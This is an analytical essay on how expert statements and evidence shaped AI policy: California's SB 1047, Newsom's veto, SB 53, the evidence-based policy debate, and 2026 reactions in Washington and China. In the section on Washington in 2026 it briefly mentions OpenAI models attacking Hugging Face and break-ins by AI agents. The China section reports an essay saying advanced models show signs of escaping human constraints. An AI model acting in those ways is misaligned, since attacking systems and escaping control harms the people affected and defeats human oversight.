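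*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, includes endorsements of the bill by Hinton and Bengio. Wiener's staff described them as the two most cited machine learning researchers in the world. They also cited a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety to get more priority and 73 percent were seriously concerned about AI reaching dangerous groups. The figures appear to come from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Wiener's staff left out that survey's most famous result, a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, which was sensible because the bill was about weapons and cyberattacks.

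Legislative staff matched the evidence to the bill less carefully. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, quoted the pause letter at length and the extinction statement in full, and listed the best-known signatories. It then said that although the future was unclear, the need to respond to these potential harms "now is evident". It did not mention LeCun or anyone else who disagreed in that passage.

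One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that had published the extinction statement. This is the clearest documented link between the statement and a bill, although it shows the organisation's influence more than the influence of the statement's several hundred signatures.

In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) repeated the passage almost word for word. This staff analysis opened with the AI employees' *Right to Warn* letter and used its phrase "potentially resulting in human extinction" to describe the loss of control that the bill was meant to guard against. The employees had named that outcome as a possible risk without giving evidence for it, but the staff quoted the phrase as if it described the problem. The staff did acknowledge the limits of the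 evidence on existing systems. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

No study of an existing model could have directly shown what future models would do. Wiener argued in the Senate analysis that safety tests had found warning signs in current models but no hazardous capabilities. Those findings were relevant evidence for requiring tests of the next generation, and would have supported the bill better than the extinction statement did.

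### The letters of August 2024

On 7 August, with the bill close to a final vote, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. They cited no studies, but wrote that "as some of the experts who understand these systems most", they were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing.

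They also answered investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction, writing that if this were true, companies should not object to being accountable for preventing them. This argument is weak, because a company must pay for tests, lawyers and insurance even if the disaster never comes. Their better argument was that the bill was modest. It required no licence, relied on companies' own risk assessments and did not make them strictly liable for catastrophes, so it needed less evidence to justify it than a ban would.

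The same day, Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She wanted the legislature to set the bill aside for further study because much of it lacked "a sound evidentiary basis".

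For her claim about mass casualties, Lofgren cited a preprint by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others about openly released models. They had found existing research insufficient to measure how much risk such models add, which does not show that the risk is small. If Lofgren meant that no AI model had yet caused mass casualties, she was right, but nobody had claimed that one had.

Her objection to the state of testing was much stronger. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, a company may release a dangerous model that passed its tests, or face liability for failing a meaningless test. But the lack of reliable tests also makes it hard for a company to show that its model is safe, which can be a reason for caution.

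Four days later, Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. He cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, testimony by Dario Amodei, guidance from the federal standards institute and a biologist's warning about new pathogens. Two committees had used the extinction statement to support his bill, but by August he was writing that, whatever people thought of "Terminator"-style existential risks, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". The statement had probably become a liability, because it let opponents argue against extinction instead of against testing for cyberattacks and weapons. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, was still doing so at the end of the month, when one of its directors said in *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024) that the legislature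 was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies".

The bill's opponents also included a famous scientist, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who criticized it in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the US ecosystem* (Li, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with her. Bengio replied in his own Fortune article (2024), calling the bill "technically sound". Legislators who wanted to follow expert opinion could therefore find support for either position.

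Li objected to what the law would do and did not say that the evidence of catastrophic risk was immature. She argued that it would hold developers liable for other people's misuse, discourage open-source work and deprive university researchers of models. She was especially worried that a "kill switch" would let companies disable programs that others had downloaded. The Assembly staff had explained in June that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer still controlled, so her main example was out of date. Li's expertise in computer vision and Hinton's in neural networks did not make her an authority on the bill's wording or him an authority on its costs. Li argued from evidence only after the 2025 AI summit in Paris, when she told Stanford HAI that governments should "lead with science, not science fiction".

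Eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August. They repeated that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call (2024). Amendments then softened the bill, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that there was still "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They cited statistical work that had undermined a well-known claim about sudden jumps in models' abilities. They also relied on expert opinion. They said testimony by the linguist Emily Bender contradicted the bill's assumptions, and they referred to consultations with their own expert staff. They supported the claim that openness is critical to safety with the signed but unreferenced statement on Mozilla's site.

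| Document | Position | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate Judiciary Committee, April | For an earlier version | Pause letter, extinction statement, a think tank report, early warning signs in tests |
| Bengio and colleagues, 7 August | For | The signatories' own expertise |
| House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | Against | A preprint and a federal report, both on open models |
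| Wiener, 11 August | For | Company documents, federal guidance, press reports quoting specialists |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Against | Research papers, Bender's testimony, the Mozilla-hosted statement |

Neither side had peer-reviewed evidence on whether future models would cause mass casualties. Wiener's sources were the most relevant because they dealt with the specific harms the bill covered, but several came from companies describing their own products.

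### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) named no scientist and no signed statement. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. He wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

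Newsom therefore accepted the case for precaution but still asked for better evidence. He objected mainly to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He thought that focusing on the largest and most expensive ones could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He gave no evidence for that prediction either, and it would be a better reason to add dangerous small models to the law than to leave large ones out.

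Newsom didn't say what result of a trajectory analysis would justify a law, so supporters could not know when they had met his demand, and he could always ask for more. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), and said any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

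Neither the votes in the legislature nor Newsom's veto proves whether the warnings were effective. Google and other large companies had lobbied against the bill, as had supporters of open-source software, and Newsom may have been thinking about jobs and investment as much as about evidence.

### The evidence behind SB 53

Newsom announced that Li and other researchers would help the state develop the analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener quoted the report's finding that AI companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

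Wiener used the report to support a new bill, SB 53. In an analysis for the California Legislature, his office cited the report's "growing evidence" of severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed the veto as an example of the evidence dilemma. The committee added requirements based on the report, such as disclosing when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described the law in its announcement as "responsive to the recommendations in the report".

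This is the best-documented case of evidence leading to a law, because the officials said at each step what they were responding to. The evidence came from a group of experts who had read many kinds of sources, including tests that companies had run on their own models and published without journal review, so it was not peer-reviewed proof in the usual sense. Legislators still relied on expert judgment, but this time the experts had written down their reasons and sources, and the group included a leading opponent of the previous bill.

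SB 53 also required less than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. SB 1047 would also have banned releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 does not. Newsom may have signed SB 53 because the evidence was better or because the law was weaker, and the record doesn't show which. The four professors had predicted in August 2024 that dropping SB 1047 would look like a mistake within a year. The companies' reports support the professors' expectations about capabilities, but not necessarily their view of the bill.

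### What to do when evidence is missing

Largely the same people took part in the academic argument. Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, is the first author of *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. The other authors include Arora, Li, Chayes, Cuéllar and Dawn Song, a signatory of the extinction statement. The paper opens with the observation that evidence may seem an obvious basis for policy, but its use is "far from inevitable" in the messy process of policymaking.

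Casper and colleagues circulated *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* five months before this article, though the two are often contrasted. They were answering the demand for high evidentiary standards that Bommasani's group made in its 2024 essay and Newsom repeated in his veto.

The two groups differ mainly on what a lawmaker should infer from missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues had treated it as a reason to hold back from heavy commitments, whereas Casper and colleagues blame part of the gap on companies' secrecy, which a government rewards by waiting. With SB 1047, for example, Lofgren wanted more evidence about advanced models, but the companies best placed to supply it were the ones the bill would have required to test those models.

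But Bommasani and colleagues can fairly answer that secrecy justifies a duty to disclose, which makes up much of SB 53, without justifying every other duty in SB 1047. A company that hides its test results may have good or bad ones, and a regulator can't always assume the worst.

A list of signatures adds little to either argument. Bommasani's group wants evidence about particular risks, which signatures cannot provide, while Casper and colleagues base their case for new rules on the gaps in the evidence. They also warn that industry funding and the field's own culture influence what researchers study. Because experts form their opinions partly from those studies, the warning also applies to their opinions, whether they worry about extinction or think the idea absurd.

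### Washington in the autumn of 2026

By September 2026 there was far more evidence that AI systems could be hard to control, including the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Officials in Washington who refused to slow down mostly did not dispute this evidence.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closest to rejecting the warnings outright. In TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026), he described Jacob Coxon's post as "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears collected in "one well-written tweet". Michael was guessing why people agreed with Coxon, and his description doesn't address whether Coxon was right. Michael also had a stake, because the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use and was moving its classified work elsewhere. But Coxon had just left Anthropic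 and accused it of acting irresponsibly, so attacking him would have been an odd way to discredit the company.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a strategic reason not to pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as Axios reported, adding that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". He spoke on the day Coxon resigned, so he may not have been replying to Coxon. More research on loss of control would not directly answer his argument, which was about what China would do. But his conclusion still depends on the size of the risk, because winning the race offers no protection if AI is likely to escape control whoever builds it.

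President Trump made a similar argument days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and complained of "negative forces" raising the subject, though he allowed that the government could "put guardrails" on AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared his position with five national polls from 2026. Between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. In a Fox News poll in January, before the September warnings, 59 percent had already said that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Later figures were mostly higher, but the pollsters worded their questions differently, so the polls can't establish how many people changed their minds because of the warnings.

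On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026). By December, six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

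The timing suggests that the insiders had some effect, but it is the only evidence for that. The White House was also dealing with the break-ins by AI agents, an approaching election and requests from the companies themselves. The scientists at Ditchley Park had already asked for audits in 2023. The companies accepted supervision of their work, without the slower pace that Amodei had wanted. Coxon had asked for even more, so the accord does not show that the government had accepted his warning.

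### China's official warnings

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knew of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong article *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

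The essay appeared two months after the American warnings, but Chinese officials had been talking about loss of control for years. MIRI's July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects their statements. In July 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to stop it at critical moments. Three years later, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI wants an international agreement and chose statements that make one look possible, so the memo doesn't show how often Chinese officials say the opposite.

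Chinese scientists may have influenced this language more than Coxon did. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the extinction statement and told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. He and Andrew Yao, who convened the international dialogues, help lead China's AI safety association. They had access to officials and years to persuade them, but the officials' statements in the memo cite neither the scientists nor the letters they signed.

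The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders do not ignore the danger, but it does not refute Bessent's view, because a government can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to stop building it. Neither the essay nor Xi's speech committed China to a pause. If China offered to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres in return for the same access in America, that would be much better evidence of what it would accept.
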